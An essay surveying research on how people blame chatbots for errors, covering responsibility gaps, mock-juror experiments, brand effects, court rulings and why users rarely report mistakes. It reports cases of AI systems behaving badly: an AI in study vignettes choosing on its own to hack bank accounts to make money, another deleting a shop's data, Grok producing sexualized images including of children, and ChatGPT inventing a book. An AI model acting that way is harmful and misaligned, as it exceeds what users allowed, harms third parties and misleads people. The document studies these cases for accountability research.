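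Altehenger and Menges also follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in thinking that people use blame to adjust their relationships. In their example, an employer responds to a butler's careless staff plans by giving the task to another employee. The employer could do much the same with an AI system that began to neglect staff plans to search for bargains online.

The butler example shows less than it appears to. Someone who replaces an unreliable program is treating it as they would an unreliable kettle, and few people would call that blaming the kettle. If it does count as blame, then people can blame a chatbot while taking the objective stance toward it, and the conclusion is much less surprising. The car example has a different problem, because the pedestrian could just as well condemn the company for building a car with those priorities, and the company could understand the complaint and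 act on it. The robot waiter is the best example because the victims are in the room with the robot but not with its manufacturer.

Most people use chatbots without bystanders, however. The shoe buyer's angry message doesn't show anyone else what the buyer cares about or comfort other customers, though it may help the buyer feel that they have stood up for themselves. Altehenger and Menges quote the philosopher Matthew Talbert, who thinks protest is largely for the protester and "for his fellow sufferers". The buyer's protest would reach those fellow sufferers only if the buyer posted the conversation or someone at the company read it.

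Blaming someone who isn't blameworthy is normally unfair, mostly because blame hurts, so this objection doesn't apply if blame can't hurt a chatbot. But blaming the chatbot may still distract people from its makers. Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, argues that people who treat AI as a moral agent lose sight of its makers' interests, which makes it easier for the makers to escape responsibility. Altehenger and Menges accept this concern, but reply that they have argued only that there is a reason to blame chatbots, which other reasons can outweigh. They add that sometimes no person is to blame, and that sometimes it may be important to respond before anyone can find the culprit. Their view is therefore compatible with telling users to blame the company and not the chatbot, at least when the company is at fault and can be identified in time.

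### Whether it demeans the user

*AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen, 2025) raises a different kind of objection, arguing that treating a chatbot as a moral partner is bad for the user's own dignity. It starts from the philosopher Stephen Darwall's account of moral demands. If a man is standing on your foot, you can simply demand that he move, without having to persuade him that the world would be better if he did. In doing so, you claim a certain moral standing for yourself and treat him as someone who can understand the demand and make demands of his own.

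Van der Rijt and colleagues argue that this recognition has to be mutual. If you grant something moral authority over you when it can't recognise yours, you place yourself beneath it. They compare chatbots to Incitatus, the horse that the Roman emperor Caligula supposedly wanted to make a consul. If the senators had to seek the horse's advice and treat it as a colleague, they would be humiliated, even though the horse meant no insult.

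They consider some uses of chatbots harmless, such as asking for the weather forecast in Oslo, because that is only a command. Asking which sources on the Middle East are most reliable is more doubtful, in their view, because it presupposes that the chatbot can exercise judgment. They consider companion chatbots the worst case. They also see a problem with complaints. A chatbot might offer the shoe buyer the same refund, in the same kind words, as a sympathetic employee would, but they think it can't sincerely acknowledge that a wrong has occurred, which someone who complains also wants.

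The argument is weak for casual thanks. Parents thank a baby for handing them a spoon, knowing the baby can't properly return the courtesy, and nobody thinks the parents have lowered themselves. Van der Rijt and colleagues accept that a throwaway "thank you" to a toaster is harmless. They worry about pressure, as when an employer insists that staff thank the toaster and sound as if they mean it, and they believe chatbots are becoming similarly hard to avoid. But a user who types "thanks" out of habit is under no such pressure and hasn't granted the chatbot authority over anything.

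Resentment doesn't look much like submission either. The angry shoe buyer is claiming a right to better treatment, so van der Rijt and colleagues would have to say that it is demeaning to treat the chatbot as able to respond to that claim. The objection works better against companies, because a firm that sends complaints to a chatbot can avoid having anyone acknowledge them. An online form can't acknowledge a complaint either, but unlike a chatbot, it doesn't imitate someone who can.

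### Harms with nobody to blame

It isn't always clear which person the user should blame instead. Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* quotes a 2004 example from Andreas Matthias, in which a lift learns from the traffic in an office building to reduce waiting times. One day it leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted or controlled this, because the lift had changed its own settings as it learned. People usually hold someone responsible only for what they could have controlled or foreseen, and the lift itself can't be held responsible. Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, where a machine causes harm and no person seems fairly to blame.

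Löhr argues that chatbots create a further gap when they state or promise something. If a friend promises to turn on your oven at six and forgets, the friend owes an explanation to you in particular. Löhr imagines a future voice assistant making the same mistake. The company's technicians find no defect and point out that the product is still learning its owner's habits. In Löhr's view, the company does not owe the user what the friend would have owed, and the assistant doesn't seem capable of owing anything. We must therefore either extend our idea of responsibility to chatbots or accept that we don't know what they are doing when they appear to promise.

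Both arguments describe the harm very narrowly. Perhaps nobody at the chatbot company could have foreseen that it would tell this buyer thirty days. But the company could easily have foreseen that its product would sometimes state the wrong returns policy with confidence, and it could have made the chatbot link to the shop's own page. The company fully controlled its decision to release the chatbot without that precaution. Löhr's example also depends on a product that keeps learning in the user's home. If only the company can change the model, it has a weaker case that it couldn't control the mistake.

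Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, consider the idea of a responsibility gap incoherent and prefer to talk about control gaps, which arise when an agent has less control than it ought to have. The idea of a control gap seems more useful for oversight because, even if nobody deserves blame for the thirty-day answer, we can still ask who should have been able to prevent it and make changes so that they can.

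Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, suggest that the dispute partly repeats an older one about how much weight reactive attitudes should have in a theory of responsibility. If being responsible just means being a fitting target of attitudes such as resentment, there is a responsibility gap wherever resentment has no fitting target. If responsibility can also be a duty to prevent harm or put it right, a company might be responsible even if nobody has grounds to resent it.

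Law can deal with some gaps without finding anyone at fault. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, points out that strict liability, which makes someone pay whether or not they were to blame, can ensure that victims get compensation. So can insurance funds. But he thinks that these measures leave another gap open:

1. When an agent causes harm, people look for someone who deserves punishment.
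2. As robots do more, they will cause more of the harm that people suffer.
3. So people will look to punish the robots, or the humans behind them.
4. But neither will deserve it. The robots lack the moral capacities, and the humans will not have intended the harm or been reckless or grossly negligent about it.
5. So people's desire for retribution will have no proper target.

Danaher isn't arguing against robots or claiming that this gap urgently needs filling. His evidence for the desire to punish includes experiments in which people punished those who broke a group's norms even when doing so left them worse off, and others in which they matched punishments to the offender's blameworthiness. The claim that the humans will not deserve punishment is less secure, since a company might knowingly release a system with a dangerous fault.

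Ordinary chatbot errors may not provoke much desire for retribution. In the conversations that Shao and colleagues studied, users were rarely rude to Claude even though things often went wrong. The shoe buyer probably wants a refund more than they want anyone to suffer. Danaher's retribution gap probably matters more when someone has been seriously hurt.

Rebera (2024), in *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents*, argues that people make sense of being harmed partly by revising their reactive attitudes. For example, they may let go of their resentment if they learn that the harm was an accident, or hold on to it if they learn that it was deliberate. An AI system can disrupt this process because questions about motive and character may have no clear answer. Victims can then suffer a second harm, which Rebera calls hermeneutic harm, from being unable to make sense of the first.

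Rebera thinks that this can happen whether or not responsibility gaps are real. *Hidden risks*, which develops the idea, adds that it doesn't depend on bad design, biased data or misuse. These philosophical arguments don't establish how often people suffer in this way, but they suggest that compensation alone may not be enough. Telling a victim that "it was only the algorithm" might take away the resentment without helping them understand what happened.

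### Which stance oversight needs

The case for the objective stance is that a chatbot's faults are things to find and fix. To learn whether the thirty-day answer was a one-off, someone has to ask about other shops, reword the question, and check whether the chatbot opened the returns page. These checks don't require a view about the chatbot's motives, and a user preoccupied with its supposed indifference may never make them. The objective stance also helps keep attention on the company that made the chatbot, because it treats the chatbot as a faulty product.

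Anger may also be a poor guide to what is wrong. *Who is responsible?* (2025), a paper on robot errors, cites the philosopher Kate Manne's argument that reactive attitudes often follow imbalances of power and police people's social behaviour, rather than tracking moral wrongs. If something similar is true of chatbots, users might resent one that bluntly corrects them more than one that is charming but wrong. Developers who changed their chatbot to avoid that resentment would make it worse.

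The case for the participant stance begins with the fact that people put up with many bad products. Someone who sees the lost refund as bad luck has little reason to spend an hour complaining about it. Someone who resents the loss also thinks they were owed something better, which can make a complaint seem worthwhile even when it takes more effort than the refund is worth. Serious faults may go unchallenged if nobody complains.

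*Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit that families of deceased patients brought against the insurer UnitedHealth Group in 2023. The families alleged that an algorithm, nH Predict, denied care that physicians had approved. They also alleged that the company knew the algorithm was wrong 90% of the time but kept using it because fewer than 1% of patients would appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says nobody used the tool to decide coverage.

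If the families are right, UnitedHealth was counting on patients not to protest. More resentment of the algorithm would not necessarily have helped. Some patients may have been too ill to appeal, or may not have known that they could. Appeals also had to go to the insurer, so indignation could have done some good only if it was directed at UnitedHealth.

This suggests that a user could hold both stances without contradiction by taking the objective stance toward the chatbot and the participant stance toward the company. The shoe buyer, for example, can test the chatbot calmly and write its maker a furious letter. It is hard to hold both stances toward the same thing at once, because a user who keeps in mind that a chatbot is a mechanism without a will is likely to end up merely frustrated. But people already resent companies, as many resented the tobacco firms for lying about cigarettes,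 and a company can answer a complaint, pay compensation and change its product.

Dividing the stances in this way keeps most of what makes resentment useful to oversight, though it loses a few things, such as the ability to stand up for a victim on the spot when only the machine is present. It is also harder than it sounds, because the chatbot replies within seconds and apologizes in the first person, while the company may be reachable only through a contact form several clicks away. Users have to redirect their anger deliberately when they are probably inclined to act on impulse.

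## Who is held responsible when people blame the chatbot

Users can blame a chatbot for an error without blaming its makers any less, because blame need not be a fixed amount divided between them. The shoe buyer could blame the chatbot for making up the thirty-day limit and blame the company just as much for releasing a chatbot that makes things up.

Experiments give different answers partly because some ask participants to divide a fixed number of points among the parties, while others ask them to rate each party separately. Joo's studies include both kinds. Giving the AI more points leaves fewer for everyone else only when the total is fixed. Compensation usually works like a fixed total because someone has to pay, while everyday blame is probably closer to separate ratings.

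### When jurors learn that the AI can't be at fault

American courts can't hold an AI system liable, because it isn't a legal person and can't pay damages. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered experiment on what people do with the AI's share of the fault once they know this. The mock jurors were 199 US adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each judged two of four stories, which produced 398 records.

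In every story, someone lost $100,000 after another person used an AI system. In one, an author emailed an unpublished novel to an editor friend, who uploaded it to a chatbot to get feedback. The company trained its system on the upload, other users got the chatbot to reproduce long excerpts, and the author lost a book deal. The experiment had three phases:

1. Participants divided the fault among the victim (the author), the user (the editor), the company and the AI system.
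2. They learned that the AI system was not a legal person, and divided the fault again among the other three.
3. They learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and could change them once more.

Of the 190 jurors who passed the comprehension checks on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one. The AI received some of the fault in 97 of the 389 records that passed. Jurors who blamed the AI differed in how they saw its relationship to the company. One gave 65% of the fault to an AI that had deleted a shop's data, and saw no reason to blame the company separately because it hadn't been directly involved. Another gave the AI 35% for the same deletion but pointed out that the company's settings had allowed it. Only the first clearly blamed the AI instead of the company that made it.

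In the second phase, much of the AI's share went to the user or the victim, which Nguyen and colleagues call blame leakage. How much leaked depends on where the share should have gone. For example, three participants who judged the story of the novel had all started by assigning 10% to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI.

| Participant | Author | Company | Editor | What happened to the AI's 15% |
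|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10% | 55% | 35% | The company took all of it |
| P099 | 12% | 47% | 41% | All three shared it in proportion to their existing fault |
| P033 | 25% | 30% | 45% | The author and editor took more than all of it |

The absolute measure assumes that the company should take the AI's whole share, so any net increase for the victim and user counts as leakage. P033 raised the author's share by 15 points and the editor's by 10, so the leakage was 25 points. That is more than the AI's original 15 because P033 also lowered the company's share by 10.

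The proportional measure assumes everyone's share should grow at the same rate. Without the AI, the other three had a total of 85 points, so the author's 10 becomes 10/85, or 11.8%. The company's share becomes 47.1% and the editor's 41.2%. P033 gave the author 13.2 points more than this and the editor 3.8 points more, for a total of 17 points of leakage. P099's answer counts as leakage on the absolute measure but not on the proportional one.

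Blame leaked in 71 of the 97 records (73%) on the absolute measure and in 26 of 95 (27%) on the proportional measure, which can't be calculated when the AI was entirely at fault. These are about 18% and 7% of all 389 records.

Both assumptions have some legal support. The law generally holds employers responsible for their employees' faults, which favours the absolute measure if an AI is like an employee. But when one defendant can't pay, American courts usually divide the unpaid share among the others in proportion to their fault. The lower figure is better evidence that people turn against victims and users, because someone who divides the AI's share proportionally may only be making the numbers add up to 100. The higher figure is more relevant to victims' losses, since they lose the money whatever the juror's reasons.

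If the editor in P033's record had no money and each defendant paid only its own share, the author would collect $30,000 from the company, compared with $55,000 if the company had taken on the AI's fault. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest joint and several liability for those who carelessly deploy or use generative AI, which would let a victim recover from any defendant at fault the full amount owed. The author could then collect $75,000 from the company. This wouldn't help in the 23 records where blame shifted only to the victim, because the victim's own fault still reduces the award.

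The third phase suggests that few jurors would invent a little fault for a rich company to make it pay for everyone, which is one worry about such a rule. After participants learned of a rule that made small changes in fault percentages matter a great deal, they moved across the critical threshold in only 10 of 258 records. Participants who learned of rules without a threshold crossed the same lines in 3 of 131 records.

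The leakage figures warrant caution. About a quarter of the records that blamed the AI came from two stories in which the researchers had deliberately given the company no causal part in the harm, so moving the AI's share to the user in those records isn't obviously unfair. The experiment also had no control group that divided the fault twice with the AI as an option both times. People change their minds when asked again, so some blame would have shifted to victims and users anyway. Unlike real jurors, the participants didn't discuss the case with anyone.

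### Whether developers escape blame

When people rate each party's blame separately, they seem to place plenty of blame on an AI's developer even when they also blame the AI. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave British and American participants stories about an AI that hacked into bank accounts. In some versions, the user had told it to do this. In others, the user had only asked it to make money quickly, and the AI chose the method. Participants rated each party's blame from 0 to 100.

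One of the studies added the AI's developer to the stories. In stories where the user ordered the hack, the developer had found in testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In stories where the AI chose the hack, the developer had not tested it enough. The table compares this study's ratings with those from an earlier study whose stories mentioned no developer.

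| Story | Blame for user | Blame for AI | Blame for developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack, no developer mentioned | 87 | 47 | – |
| User orders the hack, developer ignored test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| AI chooses the hack, no developer mentioned | 50 | 74 | – |
| AI chooses the hack, developer tested too little | 36 | 68 | 82 |

When the AI chose the crime itself, participants blamed it a good deal more than when it followed orders, and they blamed the developer slightly more too. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a machine's autonomy shields its developer from blame. However, the stories made the developer easy to blame by spelling out what it had done wrong, whereas users of real chatbots rarely know what testing a company did or skipped.

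Carro and Lagnado also conclude that adding a developer lowers blame for the user but not for the AI. The evidence for this is weaker, because the pattern appears only in the story where the AI chose the hack and the comparison is between different groups of participants in separate studies. Blame fell by 13 points for the user, which was just significant, and by 5 for the AI, which was not, but the difference between the two drops was not significant. The story with the developer also added that the user had gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised, which should have made the user look worse.

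The researchers suggest that adding a human to the story changes only how people judge the other humans. Another of their studies points to a different explanation. It had no developer but described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Blame for the user fell even further, from 50 to 28. So a user may seem less important when more parties, whether people or programs, come between the request and the harm.

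The shoe buyer's part in the error looks smaller once someone explains how the company built and tested the chatbot. The same effect may explain why the mock jurors moved blame toward users and victims when they could no longer blame one of the other parties. But the two experiments aren't directly comparable, because the jurors had to make their percentages of blame add up to 100.

### What happens to the brand

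People who blame a company may also think less of it and be less willing to help it. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Abi, 2021) reports eight experiments on how people respond to a brand after an error by an algorithm or by its staff. People were generally more forgiving when the algorithm was at fault. In one experiment, participants read that an electronics retailer had run a charity appeal about the "Chinese virus". They could then donate part of their 150-cent payment through the retailer. Those who read that an algorithm had designed the appeal gave 21 cents on average, compared with 8 cents when managers had designed it.

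An experiment about faulty cruise control supports an explanation based on mind perception. Participants thought the algorithm was less capable of planning and self-control than the employees, and held it less responsible for the defect. Those who held the source of the error less responsible also tended to think better of the carmaker. If this explanation is right, people forgive the company because the harm looks more like an accident, not because they blame the algorithm instead.

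If the explanation is right, companies should get less forgiveness as their algorithms come to seem more human, and Srinivasan and Abi found that they do. In another experiment, a financial firm's program had lost customers' money. Participants rated the brand more favourably when an unnamed program had made the mistake than when a human manager had, but this advantage disappeared when the program was called Charles. It also disappeared when participants read that an algorithm used machine learning, and when customers had been interacting with the algorithm. People judged the institution more harshly for an algorithm's error than for a human's when the task called for subjective judgment, such as assessing a university applicant's personality.

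Most chatbots have a name, learned from data and interact with customers, and many give subjective advice, so the companies that run them probably can't expect much of this forgiveness. Joo's experiments suggest that a human-like chatbot may attract more blame, and it may also bring more blame on its company. Carro and Lagnado note a conflicting result in Joo's work, where people who saw more of a mind in an AI held the humans less accountable. But some of Joo's participants had to divide a fixed total of blame, so blaming the AI more meant blaming the humans less. Liking a brand less is also different from judging it responsible. The brand experiments predate ChatGPT, and people may react differently to errors now that they expect chatbots to make them.

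After an algorithm's error, people thought better of a carmaker that promised more technological supervision than of one that promised more human supervision. Srinivasan and Abi advise marketers to publicise only technological supervision. A company that followed this advice could still employ people to check its algorithm, but it would have less reason to tell customers about them.

### Blaming the person who used it

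Observers often blame the user as well. For *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 people who were not AI experts and showed them seven invented ChatGPT conversations in which the AI behaved badly. In one, it recommended a hotel inside a volcano to someone planning a trip to Hawaii. In another, it won three coin tosses in a row against a user who had to donate to charity after losing. In every conversation, some interviewees found fault with the user, for reasons such as writing a vague request, gambling with a chatbot, or arguing with it instead of closing the window.

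Interviewees who blamed the user didn't necessarily excuse the developer. Some held the programmers responsible because they were the source of anything the AI did. But the more experienced users often blamed poor prompting. This could be a problem if less experienced people ask them for help with a chatbot's mistake and are told they asked the wrong question. Banks analysed the interviews alone, and the sample is too small to show how common these views are. The interviewees were also judging strangers. Users who have lost money themselves are probably less inclined to think it was their fault, and Srinivasan and Abi cite earlier work in which people showed a self-serving bias when explaining good and bad service from computers.

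Madeleine Clare Elish described a related pattern in a 2019 paper, *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it, and this protects the system and its makers. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the plane and stalled it. Elish argued that public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes and paid less attention to how automation had left them unprepared.

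Experiments on whether people blame the operator more than the machine have had mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues describe one study in which people blamed an automated car less than its human driver when both had made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more than human ones. Whether an operator becomes a crumple zone may depend less on a general bias in favor of machines than on who can give their account afterwards. An airline or manufacturer can commission experts and publish its own version of a crash, while a pilot who died in it can't respond.

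Chatbot users are in some ways worse placed than pilots, because they have no training and usually can't see why the system gave its answer. Most chatbots also display a notice saying that they can make mistakes, which the company can cite in response to any complaint. There would be little point in asking a chatbot if users had to check every answer, although the notice is true and the shoe buyer could have checked the shop's website. The mock jurors judged stories in which the user and the victim were different people, but the shoe buyer is both, so blame that shifts from the chatbot to either role would fall on the buyer.

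### The Grok "apology"

A case from early 2026 shows how a chatbot's own words can make it less clear who is responsible. In late December 2025, users of the social network X were asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or less. Grok posted the results publicly, and some of the images showed children.

A user then asked Grok to write a heartfelt apology explaining what had happened to anyone who had missed it. Grok's account posted that it deeply regretted producing a sexualized image of two young girls on 28 December, called this "a failure in safeguards", and said xAI was reviewing the problem. News outlets reported that Grok had apologized. Kyle Orland pointed out in the technology magazine Ars Technica that some outlets also repeated the assurance that fixes were coming, although neither X nor xAI had confirmed it.

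Orland compared this post with another from the same account. A different user had asked for a "defiant non-apology", and Grok had written that some people were upset about an image, that it was "just pixels", and that anyone who couldn't handle innovation should log off. Grok wrote both posts at users' request, so there is no more reason to treat the first as xAI's position than the second.

The company's own responses were quite different from the apology. Reuters asked xAI for comment and received the reply "Legacy Media Lies". In early January, X's safety account said that X removed illegal content and suspended the accounts responsible. It added that anyone who prompted Grok to make such content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Later that month, after regulators in several countries had begun to investigate, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing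 pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

For several days the only apology came from a program that couldn't change its own safeguards, while the company's statement put the responsibility on users. The users who asked for these images deserved a good deal of blame because they acted on purpose, but that doesn't excuse the company. Under the Path Model, blame for an unintentional failure depends on whether someone should and could have prevented it, and X's later restrictions suggest that it could have acted earlier.

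The headlines probably did some harm, because readers who believed xAI had admitted a failure and was fixing it had less reason to demand an answer from the company. Journalists can avoid this mistake by reporting the prompt along with the reply, and by looking for a person at the company who will take responsibility for the statement.

### What courts have decided

Courts have been less willing to treat a chatbot as a separate party. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case in British Columbia, Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said customers could book at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

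Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right policy by following the link. The tribunal replied that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

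Air Canada's two arguments would have shifted the blame first to the chatbot and then to the customer, much as some of the mock jurors shifted it. The tribunal rejected both arguments. Its decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning is simple enough for them to adopt.

*Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results, had wrongly connected two Munich publishers with scams and subscription traps. None of the linked sources made the connection, and the AI had apparently confused the publishers with other firms. The Regional Court of Munich treated the summaries as Google's own statements, not as ordinary search results, and issued a temporary injunction barring Google from repeating the claims. In June, Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*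 (2026) reported that Google said it would appeal.

In each case, the court needed only to decide whose false statement it was, not whether an AI system can deserve blame. A philosopher might still see a responsibility gap, since nobody at either company chose the false statement.

The shoe buyer's case falls somewhere between the two. Air Canada's chatbot described the airline's own policy, whereas the buyer asked a general chatbot about someone else's shop. The Munich ruling does cover statements about other businesses, but those businesses brought the case and won an order to stop the statements, not compensation for a reader who had believed the summary. The EU's new product liability rules, which Nguyen and colleagues cite as a precedent for joint and several liability, treat software as a product and apply to products released from 9 December 2026. The rules cover injuries, damaged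 property and lost data, but not a purely financial loss such as a missed refund.

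## How users' feelings change which errors get reported

A developer learns of a chatbot's error from a user only if the user notices it, attributes it to the chatbot, thinks it worth reporting, and reports it somewhere the developer will look. This is harder when the error becomes apparent only later. The shoe buyer could have pressed the thumbs-down button as soon as the chatbot said thirty days, but had no reason to until the shop refused the refund.

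Users who notice an error may not report it if they blame themselves. A buyer who thinks "I should have told it which shop" may no longer see the wrong answer as the chatbot's mistake. In Banks's interviews, the more experienced users often blamed ChatGPT's bad answers on poor prompts. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes something that may be similar in 10,536 ChatGPT messages from 36 American undergraduates. When ChatGPT missed the point, some students explained themselves again, with messages such as "no i mean without using boolean". Such a message corrects the chatbot but sounds as though the student had been unclear. Researchers don't seem to have tested directly whether self-blame reduces reporting, but someone who rewords a question until the answer works has little reason to report the earlier failures.

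### Courtesy toward the computer that asks

People tend to soften criticism when the person they are criticising asks for it. A hairdresser who holds up a mirror and asks "How's that?" will probably hear fewer complaints about the haircut than a friend who asks the next day.

Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are People Polite to Computers?*, tested whether people extend this courtesy to machines. They ran two studies with 30 participants each, one with computers that used text and one with computers that used a voice. Participants did a task with a computer and then rated its performance on the same computer, on an identical one, or on paper. In both studies, people who answered on the same computer rated it more favourably than the other two groups did, and their ratings varied less.

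Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, describes the procedure for an early version of the experiment, which Nass and other colleagues published in 1994. The computer taught participants 20 facts about American culture, gave them a 12-question test, and told everyone they had got eight right. It also praised its own teaching, so that the polite answer would be obvious. The researchers otherwise tried not to make the computer seem human. It had no face or voice, and called itself "this computer" instead of "I". Participants then rated how well words such as "helpful", "competent" and "friendly" described the session.

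If people treat chatbots the same way, a chatbot that asks "Was this helpful?" will get kinder ratings than its answers merit. The ratings will also vary less, so developers will learn less about which answers were bad.

However, the evidence for this courtesy is thin. With about ten people in each group, chance could have produced a large difference or exaggerated a small one. Heyselaar repeated the 1994 experiment with 132 people and found no difference. Participants gave the computer an average of 5.7 out of 10 whether they answered on that computer or on another one. In the original, the averages were 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on another. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry about the 1999 paper in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat it, a 2020 experiment with robots by Leichtmann and Nitsch that also failed.

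Heyselaar suggests that people are polite to machines only while the machines are new to them. A computer that talked about its own performance was new in the early 1990s. Participants in 2022 may instead have assumed that the two computers shared their data, and so been equally polite on both. If so, chatbot users may be as polite on a website's feedback form as they are in the conversation, because they probably assume that both go to the same place.

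Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a language model. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* mentions Heyselaar's result but predicts that people will treat language models socially anyway, because the models are still new and give more social cues than a desktop computer. This is plausible, but it is only a prediction. Some older evidence also suggests that people care less about what a computer thinks of them. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to please or appease an interviewer they thought was human than one they thought was a computer.

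The closest evidence about modern chatbots concerns warmth. In *Influencing human-AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, researchers told people that an AI was caring, that it was manipulative, or that it had no motives. Everyone then talked to the same AI. People who thought it was caring rated it as more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its task. These ratings may partly reflect real differences between the conversations. According to Scientific American, people who expected a caring AI were more positive toward it, and it became more positive in return.

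The people who thought the AI was caring may also have sincerely believed that it performed better, rather than just being polite. If so, that limits what a company can do to get franker feedback. A separate form might help users who notice an error but don't like to mention it, though it won't help those who like the chatbot so much that the error seems trivial, or who never think to look for one.

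### What angry users do

Anger might make users more willing to report an error, but an angry user can also stop using the chatbot instead. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 36 students' ChatGPT logs from December 2022 to January 2024. They used a language model to sort the messages into types, such as requests for code or expressions of frustration, then tested which types predicted how much a student would use ChatGPT the following week.

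Frustration was one of the strongest predictors of lower use, with a coefficient of −11.93. Only messages in which students corrected or reworded a prompt (−12.62) and those in which ChatGPT said it was unable to do something (−12.03) had larger negative coefficients. In one conversation, ChatGPT said it couldn't see two pages of a colouring book that a student wanted to compare. The student replied "dumbass", and the conversation ended.

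This pattern is consistent with anger driving users away before they report anything, but it doesn't prove it. The logs contained only the conversations and their dates, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the frustrated students had pressed the thumbs-down button or written to OpenAI. Frustration also may not have caused the drop in use. Students used ChatGPT most around midterms and finals, when they were probably also more easily frustrated, and would have used it less afterwards anyway.

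It's also unclear whether frustrated students left for good. When Ammari and colleagues analysed how long students kept using ChatGPT, frustration was not a significant predictor. Wrong or inconsistent answers predicted longer use, with a hazard ratio of 0.01, which would mean a 99% lower risk of stopping. An effect this large is hard to believe, and is probably mostly a result of fitting a complicated model to 36 students. The safest conclusion is that some annoyed students used ChatGPT less for a while.

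Students who stayed often got angry at ChatGPT itself. One wrote "i said its A, so say that", as though the chatbot knew the right answer and was refusing to give it. Another spent 91 turns trying to fix some code, and ChatGPT apologized in 15 of its replies but never produced a version that worked. A developer could learn a lot from reading that conversation, but the student had complained only to the chatbot.

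Errors also go unreported when nobody gets angry. One student asked for recent young-adult novels, and ChatGPT recommended one that it had made up, with a plot and a publication date. The student asked where to find the book, and ChatGPT suggested bookshops or libraries. The student then asked one unrelated question and left. Other students became more polite after an error. One had to repeat a question because ChatGPT kept getting it wrong, and then reassured it that "there is no issue tho".

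Users may not report an error to the developer once the chatbot has corrected it. A student noticed that ChatGPT had marked three statements as true but given the total as two. ChatGPT apologized and corrected the total, and the student wrote "okay thank you" and moved on. The student had no further reason to complain, but the same mistake could still mislead someone who didn't check the total.

These conversations are nearly three years old or older, and newer models make different mistakes. But users' reasons for not reporting mistakes depend less on the model. The student who got the corrected total had what they needed, and the one who asked for a novel may never have learned that the book didn't exist.

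Anger may also draw attention to the wrong problems. In the regression, ChatGPT's statements about its limits (−12.03) predicted lower use at least as strongly as its wrong or inconsistent answers (−9.37). A user can see at once that a chatbot has declined to help, but may never discover that a confident answer was false. If developers hear mainly about what annoys people, the reports they get may overrepresent honest refusals relative to plausible errors like the thirty-day limit.

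### Dissatisfaction that never becomes a rating

Companies seldom publish how often users press the thumbs-down button, and the 4% figure that Sharma and colleagues cite is for feedback typed in the chat. The share of errors that lead to a formal complaint or incident report is even harder to work out, because nobody knows how many errors there were. If the families suing UnitedHealth are right about how few patients appeal, formal complaints can be rare even when people's medical care is at stake, though an insurance appeal takes much more effort than a thumbs-down.

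Researchers can find out about users who say nothing by asking them. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, used a dataset in which people had marked the replies that dissatisfied them in their own ChatGPT conversations. The English part had 107 conversations with 824 user messages, of which 147 (17.8%) came right after a marked reply. Saito and colleagues tested whether software could identify those 147 messages from the text.

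The methods could detect messages that followed a dissatisfying reply, but not well. The researchers scored each method by its precision, the share of flagged messages that did follow such a reply, averaged over stricter and looser settings. Random guessing would score 17.8%. The best methods scored about 33%, so roughly two out of three flags were false alarms. GPT-5.1, a large language model from OpenAI, scored 26% when it saw only the user's message and about 20% when it also saw the reply the user was responding to.

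The task is hard because dissatisfied users can write messages that a satisfied user might also write. One dissatisfied user, who had asked for a short Instagram biography for a watch shop, wrote only "SHORTER". Another, who had asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick, then wrote "5 more". Saito and colleagues also found very similar messages in the data that followed a dissatisfying reply in one conversation and a satisfactory reply in another.

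The dataset was built around conversations with dissatisfying replies, so the 17.8% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT users are dissatisfied. The researchers also didn't record whether anyone had pressed thumbs-down, so the data can't show exactly how much dissatisfaction goes unrated. But if dissatisfaction is hard to detect even in conversations chosen for it, a developer who waits for users to say they are unhappy will miss a lot of it. The method also misses anyone who closed the window after a bad reply, since they left no next message to analyse. However, the software learned from only a few hundred examples and might do better with more.

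### Why complaint counts can mislead

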